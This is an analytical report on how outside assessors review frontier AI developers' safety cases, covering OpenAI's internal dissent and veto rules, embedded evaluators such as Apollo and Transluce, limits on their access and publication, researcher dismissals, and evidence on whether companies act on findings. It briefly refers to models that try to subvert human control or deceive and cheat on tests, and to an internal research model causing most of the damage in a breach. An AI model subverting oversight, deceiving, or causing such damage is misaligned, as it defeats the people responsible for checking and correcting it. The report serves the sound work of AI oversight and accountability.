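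This makes Claude's praise nearly worthless as evidence but hardly weakens its criticism. Anyone can check in the report that the incident is blacked out, whatever Claude's motives for saying so. The same is true to a lesser degree of employees and paid consultants. A company can therefore use conflicted reviewers to find problems, as long as it doesn't treat their silence as evidence that there are none. Anthropic also made the objection public, which a company that only wanted approval would not have done.

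### A dissenting colleague and three vetoes

OpenAI has tried to build the challenge into its own decisions. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that no frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) should continue without structured safety documentation. The paper describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability makes models behave in ways that are hard to predict.

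*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 on a Chinese financial-news site, describes the procedure. After the training team writes its safety case, a colleague looks for holes in it and writes a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The leader responsible for the run is accountable for the safety case and any incident, and OpenAI considers this when assessing that leader's performance. OpenAI was still putting the rules into practice when it published them.

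A colleague has better access than any outsider is likely to get, and knows which teams skip steps and whom to ask about it. But OpenAI also decides the colleague's pay and promotion, and the colleague may swap roles with a member of the team next month, which encourages both to be gentle. The colleague also starts from the finished case, although OpenAI could, with little extra work, have him or her write down risk pathways before reading the team's. Publishing some of the dissenting reports, with redactions, would let outsiders judge how hard the dissenters try.

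The vetoes help against pressure to finish. Suppose each of three leaders has a one-in-three chance of recognising a particular flaw. If they judged independently, the chance that at least one would stop the run is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 per cent. But they read the same case and the same dissent, so they will tend to miss the same things, and a veto does not protect against a danger that neither document mentions.

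Two other rules in the guidelines are relevant to the summer's events. The first is that a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This would not have stopped the hacking test on 27 June, because the on-call staff responded to the alert and then advised that the test could continue. The second requires an immediate pause, under a plan prepared in advance, when somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case. This could have stopped the test if the safety case included a claim that the agents were isolated.

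### Four teams inside OpenAI

The guidelines also say that auditors should have enough access to verify a safety case. A week earlier, OpenAI had set out what it wanted from outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first item was independent assessment of safety cases, covering training, evaluation, and internal and external deployment. OpenAI wanted assessors to check whether the evidence holds up and whether the team kept to the conditions in the case, and to "identify risks we may have missed", which means looking for omissions as well as errors.

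On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms.

| Organisation | What it examines | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | It can't publish what employees say without OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
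| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | It sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with choosing good organisations and letting them in voluntarily, but says that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise says that its own six-week pilot is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four teams seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal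 Slack messages. She thinks interviews are essential because employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Slack would be very useful to reviewers looking for omissions, since people write there about what annoys them at work, including controls that get in their way. Access to it would also expose much that has nothing to do with safety, such as salaries and private quarrels. As a compromise, reviewers could submit search terms, such as a monitor's name together with "turn off", and someone outside the training teams could remove irrelevant personal material from the results.

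The limit on Transluce's publications is awkward because an internal research model caused most of the damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI has locked that model away, but if Transluce found something similar in another internal model, it could not tell the public. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body above the company's management will read them. Transluce can also ask for more access as it works, and it will report which requests OpenAI approved or declined. Readers can use any refusals to see where OpenAI stopped the review.

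### The dispute with Apollo

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. They would examine whether training gives models a reason to subvert control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens while OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

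In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI was treating the entire assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale said Apollo might therefore be unable to reach a definite result (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI called the complaint a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026).

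OpenAI and Apollo may be reading the agreement differently. OpenAI's announcement divides Apollo's work into two stages and describes the access for the first, which includes selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, and researchers who can provide context. OpenAI might regard a narrow start as consistent with that, while Apollo planned to look across all four areas from the beginning. If Meinke is right about the scope, the review is severely limited, because records from one part of one model's training can't show whether other models have tried to subvert control while staff were using them, however carefully six people read those records.

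Apollo could make the complaint because OpenAI had agreed to let it publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Without that right, Apollo might have had to choose between withdrawing and publishing a report whose readers would assume it had seen everything. This right seems to be the most valuable term in the agreement, because it is useful even when the other terms fail.

### Who pays, and who approves the text?

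OpenAI's earlier terms, described in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), were stricter. Outside assessors signed confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved what they published, for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contract excerpts in the appendix also make the agreement's terms confidential, so an assessor bound by them could not freely describe the restrictions it worked under. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) opens with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post.

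Such a team may well have changed nothing, but readers can't tell, and a reviewer who knows that the company must approve the text may soften it before anyone asks. The November agreements are better in this respect. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge.

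The rule on employees' statements is harder to assess. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor is usually off at weekends. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the logs. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip, and good reviewers would check the logs anyway. If OpenAI declines to confirm the statement and the logs are out of scope, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers won't learn about the monitor.

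The more familiar worry is that money could compromise a reviewer's independence. In 2025 OpenAI offered to pay all its outside assessors regardless of the result, and some declined. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. OpenAI also must approve the staff Transluce sends. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which suggests that it values its independence, but a reviewer has an unusual reason to stay on good terms with a developer that might buy it.

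An unpaid reviewer still depends on the company, because the company can decide not to invite it back. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment in Gujarat, which the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues reported in 2013. The state required factories to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. For some factories, the experiment instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment made these changes together, so it doesn't show which mattered most, and measuring smoke is much easier than judging a safety case. But an AI regulator could copy the design by collecting a fee from developers, choosing the reviewers itself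 and having a second team repeat part of each review.

Independence can also be hard to combine with expertise, because few people understand frontier models and most of them have worked for a developer or want to. OpenAI's protocols for the embedded teams include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. These measures don't remove the problem, but readers can take a disclosed conflict into account.

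### Three dismissals in October

Interviews work only if employees feel safe answering honestly. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo.

The allegations at the time were that they had leaked plans for a less monitorable model design to the press, dealt with outsiders in ways their jobs did not allow, looked at an executive's e-mail and shared a memo meant for the board. These would be serious matters for any employer. A company that opens its most sensitive systems to outside reviewers needs staff who respect limits on what they share, and it may have good reasons not to discuss its evidence about individuals.

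In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they were the source of the leak. They say Korbak tried to follow policies the company was still writing during the investigation, and Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. They also say Wang had been given access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, asked for that access to be removed, and, when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, reported it within minutes. On the memo, they say nobody at OpenAI ever raised the allegation with them.

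People outside OpenAI can't settle these facts, but other employees will be affected regardless, because staff who don't know what is allowed will avoid even some contact that is permitted. An engineer who has noticed an unmonitored test may decide that talking to METR isn't worth the risk. The letter therefore asks OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

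In a sense OpenAI did so in November. It kept working with METR, which the three had feared it might stop, and its agreement with Apollo has explicit rules about conversations. OpenAI approves certain employees in advance, and if anyone else contacts the assessors, they have to inform the company before discussing anything of substance. Assessors can ask to talk to more people. These rules are clear, but they work badly for finding omissions, because the person who knows about a gap may be someone nobody thought to approve, and that person can't speak privately. Reviewers could avoid this problem by interviewing a random selection of staff, so that a manager who saw the list couldn't tell from it who had complained.

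### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

Finding a gap doesn't help if the company ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports, published between March 2023 and August 2026, and the companies' public responses to them. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, of which 179 were adverse and met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86 per cent), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly attributed to the finding.

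The study counts only public responses, so the 86 per cent of serious findings without one may include weaknesses that companies fixed quietly. But someone reading a safety case can't rely on a fix that was never disclosed. The remaining 25 findings show that companies can respond openly when they choose to. OpenAI did something similar before releasing its gpt-oss models, when it asked outsiders to review how it had estimated the worst that someone could do with them. It recorded which recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others.

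A safety case could list every outside finding in the same way, with its date, the company's response and the reviewer's opinion of that response. The reviewer's opinion is important because companies tend to call a problem fixed when they have blocked only the example in the report.

Governments have not done much more with the findings. The Belfer Center study found that 40 of 211 adverse findings had some effect on policy, and only one of those 40 involved binding action. The study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in industries such as drugs, energy and transport, and recommends formal rules for access, response, repair and follow-up.

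British MPs reached a similar view in the same week. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, lists ten critical gaps in the UK's arrangements, including a lack of independent verification of safety claims, a lack of legal powers to access models, and weak protection for whistleblowers. The UK AI Security Institute depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. The committee points out that this doesn't guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.
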